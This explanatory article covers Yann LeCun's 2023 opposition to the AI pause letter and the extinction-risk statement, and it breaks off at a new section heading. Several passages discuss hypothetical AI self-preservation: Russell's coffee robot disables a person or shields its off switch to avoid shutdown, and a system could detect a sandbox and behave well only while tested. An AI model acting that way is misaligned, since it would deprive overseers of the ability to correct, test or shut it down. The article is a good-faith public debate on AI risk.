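# Yann LeCun's opposition to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

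## The two appeals of 2023 and how LeCun answered them

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals warned of the dangers of artificial intelligence. In March, the pause letter, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, signed neither. Over the following months, he argued in posts, interviews and public debates that a pause was a bad idea and that fears of an AI takeover were unfounded.

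LeCun's dissent drew attention because of his standing in the field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. The AI systems in this dispute all descend from them. Journalists often call the three men the "godfathers of AI". Bengio signed both appeals and Hinton signed the extinction statement, so the disagreement divided the small group of people who had done most to make the technology possible, and outsiders could not settle it by deferring to the experts.

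### The ideas in dispute

The immediate occasion was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in mid-March 2023, about four months after its chatbot ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, GPT-4 could hold human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents, and rival companies had been rushing out similar products since ChatGPT appeared. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. LeCun calls such models "autoregressive" because they add each piece they produce to the text they use to predict the next one.

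Hardly anyone in the argument thought that GPT-4 could end humanity. Bengio said the systems of the day were nowhere near posing such a danger, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, and LeCun told an interviewer for Time's *Yann LeCun* that current systems carry "certainly no existential risk". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The disagreement was about later systems, and the people who worried about existential risk had in mind human-level AI and whatever might come after it. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people in every domain where people are capable.

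The usual argument for worry starts from alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Suppose developers build a very capable system and get this slightly wrong, so that it pursues some other goal. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since resources help with most goals and a system that is off can achieve nothing. The system would then have a reason to resist correction. Some people add a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human to far superhuman AI so fast that nobody can correct mistakes on the way. The argument still has some force without a hard takeoff, but people would then have warnings and time to fix mistakes.

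LeCun calls his alternative design objective-driven AI. Such a system would use a model of the world to plan actions that satisfy the objectives and safety limits its designers build in. Much of his later case depends on the claim that engineers can build such a system, and can do so gradually.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, though most of the press covered it a week later. The institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and its major donors included Elon Musk's foundation. Its letter complained that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". The dangers it listed were machine-made propaganda,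 extreme levels of job automation, human obsolescence and a loss of control over civilisation.

The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause, it called for governments to impose a moratorium, which would temporarily forbid a line of research.

Two days after the first wave of coverage, the Future of Life Institute tried to narrow its demand in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market, and that the call concerned only a very small pool of developers. It also referred to models "larger than GPT-4", where the letter had said "more powerful". A developer can make a model more capable without making it larger, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so an outsider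 would have struggled to tell exactly which projects had to stop.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the pause letter on 29 March, including those of Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture. By 31 March there were more than 1,800, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio, the Quebec institute's founder, co-signed on 29 March. Other signatories included Stuart Russell, an author of the standard AI textbook, and a few employees of Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*.

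At first, anyone could fill in the online form under any name, and the list came to include people who had never signed, reportedly among them LeCun. The institute then held back many new names for verification, citing "high demand".

That probably explains the first word of LeCun's answer on Twitter. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he wrote. IoT World Today quoted the tweet and reported that he later deleted it. The deletion matters little, because within two weeks he was defending the same position in public at greater length. The letter had several premises: that LLMs were coming to rival people at general tasks, that their successors might escape control, and that a halt in training would make the world safer. LeCun did not say which he meant, and rejecting any one of them would have been a reason not to sign.

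He said more on Friday 7 April, in a livestream with Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call* (2023) presents the two as joint opponents of the pause. The following week, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng blamed "AI doomsayers" for stoking widespread fear with unlikely scenarios. He and LeCun argued that governments should regulate products but not research.

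Other critics of the letter had nearly the opposite complaint. Four AI experts whose work the letter cited told Reuters they were concerned about it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, thought it overlooked Google and Microsoft's market dominance, the threat to creative workers and the companies' habit of overselling their products. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she warned that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need" now. LeCun shared her doubts about the long-term scenarios but not her support for regulation.

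LeCun kept arguing online through April. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* records his exchange on AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. On 29 April, *Le Monde* published a piece by LeCun, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites under a French title that likens the idea of slowing AI research to a new obscurantism. By early May he was calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", according to *Most Leading AI Experts Believe That Advanced AI Could Be*.

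Later events cast doubt on one remark LeCun made in those weeks. A reader's comment beneath the Twitter transcript reproduces a Facebook discussion between LeCun and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI. LeCun wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would "kill us all with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. He had earlier told CBS, when asked about AI wiping out humanity, "That's not inconceivable." By the end of May, both he and Bengio had signed the extinction-risk statement.

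### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit based in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

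The statement asked for much less than the pause letter. It set no deadline, named no model and proposed no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a list of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about which risks mattered or what to do about them. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the statement with the March letter and was struck by how short it was.

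The extinction-risk statement's brevity attracted people who had not signed the pause letter. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers signed at the outset. Goudarzi (2023) names Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies had endorsed the warning while their companies kept building the technology. A signature conveyed rather little about a signatory's views, because such a broad statement did not commit anyone to a probability, a date, a hard takeoff or a pause. Even so, the statement made it difficult to say that only people outside the field took extinction seriously.

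Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. Many critics were unimpressed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that it might be more hype, and reported complaints about exploited labour, stolen data and the energy that AI systems consume. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, was more constructive. It accepted the need for precaution against risks that had not yet appeared, but asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building such systems at all, and called for institutions that would deal with present harms and so be better prepared for new ones. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng granted that AI could bring bias, job losses and concentrated power, but said that he did not understand how it could lead to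 human extinction.

On the day the extinction-risk statement was released, Roose reported that two of the three Turing laureates had signed it and that LeCun, the third, "had not signed as of Tuesday". A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, but LeCun soon made his view explicit. At a Meta event in Paris in mid-June, he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines".

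"Preposterous", the word that became associated with LeCun, dates from the same event and had a narrower target than the headlines implied. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) quotes him applying "just preposterous" to one scenario, in which people accidentally create a superintelligent system that escapes their control before they realise what has happened. A day later, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, gave the phrase as "preposterously ridiculous" and applied it to the existential threat as a whole. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) repeats the second version and credits it to an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The difference matters for judging LeCun because someone could think an accidental, unnoticed takeover absurd and still expect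 trouble from a slower failure or from deliberate misuse.

By the autumn the public dispute had also become personal. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* describes a long argument between LeCun and Bengio in Facebook comments, which began when LeCun urged experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up.

### LeCun's interventions in 2023

- **Late March:** LeCun tweets that he did not sign the pause letter and disagrees with its premise.
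- **7 April:** He and Ng argue against the six-month pause in a livestream.
- **Late April:** He debates AI risk with Yudkowsky on Twitter and with Aaronson on Facebook.
- **29 April:** *Le Monde* publishes his piece against slowing AI research.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement without his signature.
- **Mid-June:** He calls the accidental-takeover scenario "preposterous" at Meta's event in Paris.
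- **22 June:** At the Munk Debate in Toronto he and Melanie Mitchell oppose Bengio and Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat.
- **October:** He and Bengio argue over extinction risk on Facebook.
- **October:** The *Financial Times* publishes an interview in which he dismisses the existential threat and opposes regulating AI research.

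## LeCun and Ng's case against a six-month pause, and the case for it

On 7 April 2023, LeCun and Ng explained in a livestream why they opposed the pause letter. Nobody appeared for the other side. The organisers' announcement, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), gave the pair's conclusion in its title and described the proposal as a moratorium "on generative AI", which is much broader than what the letter asked for.

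*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* is the fullest record, but software transcribed the speech and an editor then reworked it for readability, which left some errors. For example, Ng refers to a "half-month" pause when he clearly means half a year. VentureBeat's separate report gives LeCun's main points in almost the same words, but credits him with a passage on the "tremendous value" of AI that the transcript attributes to Ng. The transcript is probably right, because LeCun's next remark begins with "Right", as if he were answering someone, and Ng later repeats the passage's examples of education, health care and coaching. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported that both men thought it "premature" to implement a pause, but in the transcript LeCun applies that word to discussions of how to make human-level AI safe before anyone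 knows how to build it.

### Research and products

LeCun first responded that a delay in research and development would be "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning a deliberate effort to keep people from knowledge. He also argued that engineers learn to make a technology safer by doing research on it, so a halt would leave them knowing less about the problem that worried the signatories. He was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", as governments do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but saw no point in regulating the research behind them.

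The Future of Life Institute had tried to answer this objection in its letter. It exempted AI development in general from the pause and asked researchers to keep making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. LeCun could still be right if engineers learn about safety mainly by training ever stronger models, but his and Ng's examples do not show this. Ng pointed to instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, which had made chatbots less toxic. LeCun pointed to language models that classify text instead of writing it, which had helped social networks detect hate speech in most languages. Neither kind of work requires a model more powerful than GPT-4, so laboratories could have continued both during the pause. Ng's point about lost benefits is harder to dismiss, because he expected a model better than GPT-4 to help many people, and a pause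 would have delayed that help.

LeCun's distinction between research and products weakened his case against a pause when he applied it to OpenAI. He called GPT-4 and the company's other recent work "product development", because OpenAI no longer revealed how its products worked and had become something like a contract laboratory for Microsoft. The pause letter targeted exactly this sort of project. If training GPT-4's successor is product development, then pausing it does not hold back science, and LeCun's own rule allows governments to step in. He came close to accepting this when he said that whether to stop product development "is a question" and that governments should intervene where a product endangers public safety.

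His two claims are consistent if regulation begins at release, so that a company could train whatever it liked and the government would regulate what it offered to the public. LeCun probably had this position in mind, but it assumes that a model can do no serious harm before its release. Someone who thinks a model might escape its developers' control, or that thieves might copy it, will want rules for training as well. LeCun did not share the first worry, since he thought that AI would have no drive to dominate anyone. The case for regulating only products therefore depends on his view of the risk, and will not persuade people who hold a different one.

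### Seatbelts before cars

LeCun thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody had a blueprint for such a system. He compared it to trying to "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist". He expected future systems to be designed differently from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to be much more controllable. If so, safety research on LLMs might be of little use for their successors.

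The strength of this analogy depends on whether LLMs are an early model of the car. LeCun thought they were not, while the signatories were worried about the next few models in the same series. The analogy also weakens a claim LeCun made in the same conversation, that people smart enough to build a superintelligent system would very probably be smart enough to give it good objectives. If nobody can design the safety features before the machine exists, it is hard to see how anybody can be so confident they will work.

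LeCun thought human-level AI was far off. He pointed out that nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere without human help, though a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots couldn't clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and other tasks that seem sophisticated are fairly easy for machines, while things any ten-year-old can do are hard for them. He said fluent chatbots misled people because humans tend to mistake fluency for intelligence.

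He also offered a calculation. Developers had trained LLMs on about a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. LeCun did not mention a reading speed, but his figures imply about 260 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult:

- 260 words a minute for 480 minutes is about 125,000 words a day.
- Over 365 days, that makes about 45.6 million words a year.
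- A trillion words divided by 45.6 million is about 22,000 years.

The sum is correct, and it supports LeCun's claim that LLMs do not learn as people do, since nobody needs a trillion words to learn a language. It is much weaker evidence about how capable LLMs can become, because a system that learns inefficiently can still learn a great deal with enough data and computing power. The comparison with the teenage driver is also a little unfair, because the 20 hours of lessons come after about 16 years of seeing and moving around.

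LeCun said there was "no question" that, within the next few decades, AI would equal or surpass people in every domain where they are intelligent. He disagreed with the signatories about when this would happen and how such systems would be designed.

### Six months out of fifty years

Ng argued against the pause on the grounds that human-level AI is a long way off. If it is 50 years away, he said, it is difficult to see how stopping for six months before the other 49 and a half years would help. Six months is 1% of 50 years, but it is 10% of five years, and a tenth of the remaining time could be very valuable to people trying to prepare. Ng's objection therefore depends on his forecast. That July, Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that many leading researchers, including himself, Hinton and LeCun, had revised their estimates for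 human-level AI, which people had previously thought was decades or even centuries away.

It may be wrong to judge the pause by its share of the time left until human-level AI. Laboratories and outside experts might manage to write the shared safety protocols in six months whether human-level AI was five years away or 50. But the letter set a high standard, calling for protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the wider coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It presented the pause as a way to channel political will, which is a more modest and more believable aim.

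Ng also thought that a pause would do real harm by slowing progress. This is compatible with his view that six months hardly matters, because the harm he had in mind would immediately affect people who could use better models, while the benefit he doubted was decades away.

### Whether anyone could carry out a pause

Ng did not expect laboratories to slow down voluntarily while companies and countries were competing to build the same technology. Governments could force them to, but he called that "really terrible innovation policy" because legislators would be slowing a technology they did not fully understand. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he said the pause was unworkable without government intervention, which he said would be even worse for competition and innovation. He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research. The pause letter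 also called for auditing and public funding of safety research.

Supporters of the pause also started from competition, but saw it as the reason to coordinate. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all of them would rather slow down. A joint commitment removes that reason if the laboratories can check on one another. The letter therefore asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, the pause could apply to training runs above a computation threshold, and six months would be too short for other countries to catch up. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for rules that applied to everyone, because the less cautious firms had gained an advantage since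 the release of ChatGPT.

This is a good account of why laboratories might agree to stop together, but it does not explain who would have inspected them in April 2023. The letter called for an immediate pause and for new authorities to track large pools of computing power. No such authority existed yet, so a laboratory that distrusted its rivals would have had to take their word that they had stopped.

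Ng's own remarks make a compulsory pause look more feasible than he allowed. Later in the livestream, he reassured the audience that governments could pass laws to make companies shut down their servers "relatively quickly" if AI caused harm. A government that can do that can presumably also stop a few developers from training their next model for six months. His remaining objection is then that the law would be a bad one. Shutting down servers would also be less reliable than he suggested if LeCun was right that many useful models would soon run on modest hardware, possibly on phones, because closing a data centre wouldn't turn those models off.

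### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The Future of Life Institute's main precedent for a pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In mid-1974, according to Quartz, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg urged scientists to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments until they could evaluate the dangers. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how about 150 molecular biologists then met in California and agreed on terms for resuming work they had voluntarily stopped six months before.

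Ng thought the containment rules from Asilomar were a good idea but rejected the comparison with AI. The biologists worked with viruses that might escape and infect people, and no government can recall an escaped pathogen. For AI to escape, he said, somebody would first have to build human-level AI, which would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them. He found that implausible "for decades or maybe centuries".

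Ng presented Asilomar as his one exception to LeCun's rule against regulating technology. In doing so, he accepted that society may restrain research itself when there is a plausible path to harm, which leaves a factual disagreement about whether AI has one. The biologists had more specific grounds for concern than the signatories of the pause letter. Berg had planned to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his critics could explain fairly precisely what might go wrong. But the biologists too were acting on a suspicion, since they stopped before anyone knew whether the experiments could give people cancer.

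The episode also counts somewhat against Ng's claim that a voluntary pause cannot work. Fredrickson describes the young molecular biologists as highly competitive, yet they stopped without a law. However, most of them worked in universities and non-profit laboratories, largely on public money, and they had a tradition of regulating themselves. AI companies with investors and products to sell would probably find it harder to stop. The biologists' restraint also did not keep politicians away, which would not have reassured Ng. Fredrickson recounts about five years of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research through the courts.

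### The printing press

LeCun compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church resisted the press for fear that it would destroy society, he said, and printing did lead to the Protestant movement and a couple of centuries of religious wars. But it also spread the Enlightenment, science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire, by his account, stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. He expected AI to amplify human intelligence, perhaps enough to bring about a new renaissance, and asked why anyone would want to stop that.

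The Ottoman part of this story is doubtful. Blair (2023), in *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, summarises the historian Kathryn Schwartz's search for the sultans' supposed bans. Schwartz traced the story to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who gave no evidence for it. Various authors mention four bans, but she could confirm only two decrees, and neither forbade printing. The 1588 decree protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the 1727 decree authorised İbrahim Müteferrika to print books in Istanbul. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, also concludes that the authorities seem never to have prohibited printing. Sephardic Jews set up a press in the city in 1493, ten years after the sultan had supposedly threatened printers with death.

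A weaker version of LeCun's claim may be true. Ottoman Muslims had no press of their own until the 1720s, and historians disagree about why. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that nobody has found the famous edict, but argue that the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. On their account, printed books would have weakened the religious scholars whose support helped the sultan collect taxes. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, cites travellers who reported that Jewish printers in Istanbul were not allowed to use Arabic type. He also gives evidence of weak demand. The Medici press in Rome printed Avicenna's medical textbook in Arabic in 1593, and 810 copies were still unsold in the eighteenth century. Leber thinks imports could easily meet the demand. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors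 in the Ottoman Transition*, adds that religious scholars and calligraphers later helped run the Ottoman presses, so they did not simply oppose the technology.

LeCun's account of the Church also needs qualifying. Coşgel and colleagues note that the Church restricted works it considered heretical but never completely banned printing in Latin characters.

Even on the reading of the history most favourable to LeCun, the Ottomans restricted printing in one script for more than two centuries, whereas the pause letter asked for six months. The comparison is stronger if the pause would have lasted much longer than that. Shortly before the livestream, Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked the signatories whether their reasoning would have applied to the printing press, and how they would know it was safe to resume. The letter did not answer the second question well. It asked for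 "at least" six months and said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, but it proposed no test for that confidence.

### What would justify stopping, and why Bengio signed

An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial deployment revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product, but even then he would not ban all AI research. He distinguished real harm from potential or imagined harm, and pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no safety belts, and that engineers made them safer as problems appeared. He saw no "intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies. Aaronson's threshold was broadly similar, though he was readier to support a pause. He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be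 enough to persuade him.

LeCun's rule works well for failures that start small and that people can notice and repair. It works less well for harms that are irreversible or appear only when millions of people use a product. If the biologists of 1974 had followed the same rule, they would have continued their research until somebody fell ill. Companies were also not limiting themselves to small trials. Within days of the livestream, Ng was celebrating ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

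Another questioner asked about LeCun's disagreement with Bengio. LeCun called him a very good friend and attributed Bengio's decision to sign largely to politics. He thought Bengio considered it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit and also objected to secret research. LeCun shared only the objection to secrecy. Asked whether a few companies would own the most advanced models, he said he was not worried, because rivals would soon match OpenAI.

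LeCun's summary covers only some of the reasons Bengio had given for signing in his post two days earlier. Bengio worried about concentrated power, and about companies giving up open science under commercial pressure. But he also said that progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, and he thought people were likely to use them for political manipulation. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, so he wanted to slow the technology down while they caught up. Mila reported that he said at the letter's press conference that society was "not ready" for the negative uses of such powerful tools.

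Bengio also worried about autonomous systems that might act against human values, but he wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to say GPT-4 would become one. His case for a pause did not depend on human-level AI being near, so Ng's 50-year timeline does little to weaken it. The seatbelt analogy does not apply either, because people were already using the systems he was worried about.

Bengio's case is weakest on the remedy. A pause in training would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the market, and by his own account such systems could already deceive people. LeCun's preferred policy, regulating products, would have addressed that danger more directly. When Bengio considered whether six months was enough, he compared the pause to action on climate change, where every step in the right direction can help. That is a fair answer to the charge that a pause would be futile, but the same reasoning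 would support a pause of almost any length. It also does not show that stopping training would have led governments to write better rules, or to write them sooner.

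## Why LeCun called extinction fears preposterous, and how critics replied

LeCun applied the word "preposterous" to several different ideas in 2023. In April, he used it on Twitter for the claim that smart machines would "inevitably want to take over" or would wipe people out through carelessness. Denying that a takeover is inevitable is a modest claim, but he added that such systems would have to be "specifically designed" to do these things, which rules out accidents too. In June, according to Mogg's *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he told the BBC it was ridiculous to think that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. That month, Will Douglas Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that he dismissed the idea that such a system would take over the world. The broadest version is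 in Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), which reports that he called any fear that AI could wipe out the human race "preposterous" in an October interview with the *Financial Times*, though it quotes only that word.

He still expected machines to become smarter than people. He told the BBC that this would take years if not decades, and the *Financial Times* that it required "several conceptual breakthroughs". But he denied that such machines would wipe out humanity, and he gave several reasons.

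### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

His oldest argument dates from September 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire for power because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and natural selection gave animals the goal of survival. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one. LeCun and Zador pointed to orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance. Four years later LeCun told the *Financial Times* that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

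The article's argument covered only accidental takeover. The article predicted that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and even imagined a third world war fought by superintelligent robots under human command.

Critics replied with the argument from instrumental convergence. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell offered a small example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a shutdown is *p*:

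- If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 1 − *p* points.
- If it disables the person first, it can expect 1 point.

Disabling the person is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is only one in a million. Nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power, so the evolutionary argument does not apply to the example.

LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty of *c* points for harming someone. Disabling the person is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves them alone if *c* is larger than *p*. So LeCun was right that a simple term in the objective can remove this particular behaviour, but the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around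 its off switch instead of killing anyone. People would still lose control of that robot even though it harmed nobody, and Russell replied that the force field was another of the things he wanted to prevent.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This argument works for errands, but less well for an open-ended task, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. Finally, LeCun thought that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals do. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans are poor evidence for this, because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others.

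The argument has changed little since. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), Hinton still argues that self-preservation follows from an agent's ability to create subgoals. Boudry, who sides with LeCun, argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" misleads people, because evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that apply in every situation, whereas digital systems have narrow goals that depend on context. This reasonably describes a program that performs one task and stops. It is less reassuring about systems that companies deliberately build to pursue long-term objectives, and LeCun himself proposed building such systems.

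*The Selfish Machine* questions a different premise, that AI is not subject to natural selection. Developers keep and copy the systems that perform well, but they select mostly for usefulness to people, so the process may be closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of wolves.

### Safe objectives

If goals come from designers, safety depends on whether designers can choose good ones. LeCun thought that his own design, objective-driven AI, would make this manageable. Slides for a talk at MIT by LeCun (2023) list the ability to plan complex actions "to satisfy objectives" among the main challenges for the field. The design has separate parts for perception, a model of the world, action planning and cost functions, according to Decision Management Community's *Objective-Driven AI*. In outline, it would work like this:

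1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts where they would lead.
3. The cost functions score the predicted result. Some measure how far it falls short of the task, and others measure breaches of safety limits.
4. The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, and the system carries it out.

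An LLM, by contrast, does not search for a plan that satisfies an explicit safety limit. LeCun agreed with his critics that LLMs were hard to control. "They say it's not safe. They are right," he told Fortune, adding that such models were not the future. In a Harvard lecture the next year, LeCun (2024) said he wanted systems that can reason and plan, "yet are steerable and safe".

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves alignment unsolved. The design describes how a machine could pursue an objective, but someone still has to write cost functions that make a human-level system care about people, and Byrnes did not think anyone knew how. He expected LeCun's approach to produce AIs that follow their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity", and thought a better world model would not be enough to prevent this. In a related argument about common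 sense, he distinguished knowing that people object to murder from caring that they do, and noted that high-functioning sociopaths know this but don't care.

The most serious problem with LeCun's case seems to be that better planning makes a flawed objective more dangerous. A planner that searches thoroughly for high-scoring plans will also find those that score well only because the designers forgot to penalise something.

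LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, and wanted part of it to be trainable so that a system's handlers could correct it, much as parents teach children. He thought this would be easier than governing people, since engineers can directly edit a machine's objectives. When Bengio worried that a system might be clever enough to foil such corrections, LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another judges them. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, pointed out that the judging networks tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network learns to satisfy it, the results are poor because the generator settles on a single kind of output. Bengio thought the problem needed more research but was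 not hopeless.

LeCun also wrote on Twitter that engineers design machines to minimise costs, and that a cost cannot fall below zero, so minimising it can't cause a machine to "diverge" unless its designers are really stupid. But a lower bound on the cost does not limit what a machine will do to reach it. If the coffee robot's cost is the probability that the coffee never arrives, that cost cannot go below zero, yet the robot can still lower it from *p* to zero by disabling the person.

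LeCun made a simpler version of the claim in the *Financial Times* interview, where he suggested that developers could encode "moral character" in AI systems to keep them from going rogue. People who work on alignment have a similar goal, but they disagree with him about how hard it is to achieve.

### Turbojets, off switches and warning

LeCun did not think designers had to get everything right at the first attempt. In Paris, in an analogy similar to the seatbelt one from the livestream, he compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers eventually made jet engines extremely reliable. He told Fortune that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a program cannot affect anything outside.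 According to Taylor, he also said that a dangerous AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, and LeCun had written in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings. That method requires accidents small enough for people to survive and learn from. Whether AI accidents would be like this depends on how quickly AI improves and whether early failures are visible. Sandbox tests could also be falsely reassuring, because a system that detected the sandbox could behave well there and differently outside.

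LeCun called a hard takeoff "utterly impossible". One sympathetic reader of his exchanges thought this too strong even for the fastest scenarios, and put the chance of a takeoff lasting months above 10%. A few months may be long enough for a laboratory to notice a problem, but probably not for governments to agree on a response.

Competition is the other difficulty. "You just don't build it" works if everyone who could build the system reaches the same judgement and acts on it. In the 2019 discussion, Richard Mallah, an AI safety researcher, said there were strong pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough. The off switch is also less useful when more than one party has the system. Fortune reported that Meta released its LLaMA model only to selected researchers in 2023, but the whole model soon leaked online. LLaMA was no threat to humanity, but a developer cannot switch off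 every copy of a model after it has leaked.

LeCun argued that if a rogue or careless builder made a dangerous superintelligence, another AI could stop it. He predicted that a machine designed only to neutralise such a system would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. As an example, he said that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. The example shows only that a simple attacker can sometimes win, so it doesn't support his claim that the defender always would. Byrnes objected that good AIs can protect people from bad ones only if somebody has worked out how to build good ones, which is the alignment problem.

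### Corporations and the law

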